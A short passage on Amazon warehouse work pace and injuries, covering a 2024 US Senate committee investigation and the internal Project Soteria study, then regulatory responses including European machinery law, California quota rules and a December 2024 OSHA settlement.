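A US Senate committee's 2024 investigation, *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*, provides more direct evidence about pace. The committee obtained an internal Amazon study, Project Soteria, that linked faster work to more injuries. A second internal study looked at how many items workers in robotic warehouses could pick before their risk of injury rose. Amazon rejected the committee's conclusions and said a later review had found Soteria's analysis flawed.

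Laser scanners do not reduce the strain on workers. European machinery law already directs designers to avoid a work rate set by the machine, and California has restricted warehouse quotas since 2022. OSHA has used the general duty clause against Amazon over lifting and repetitive work. In December 2024, OSHA and Amazon settled cases at ten sites, and Amazon agreed to pay $145,000 and maintain company-wide measures against injuries from such work.
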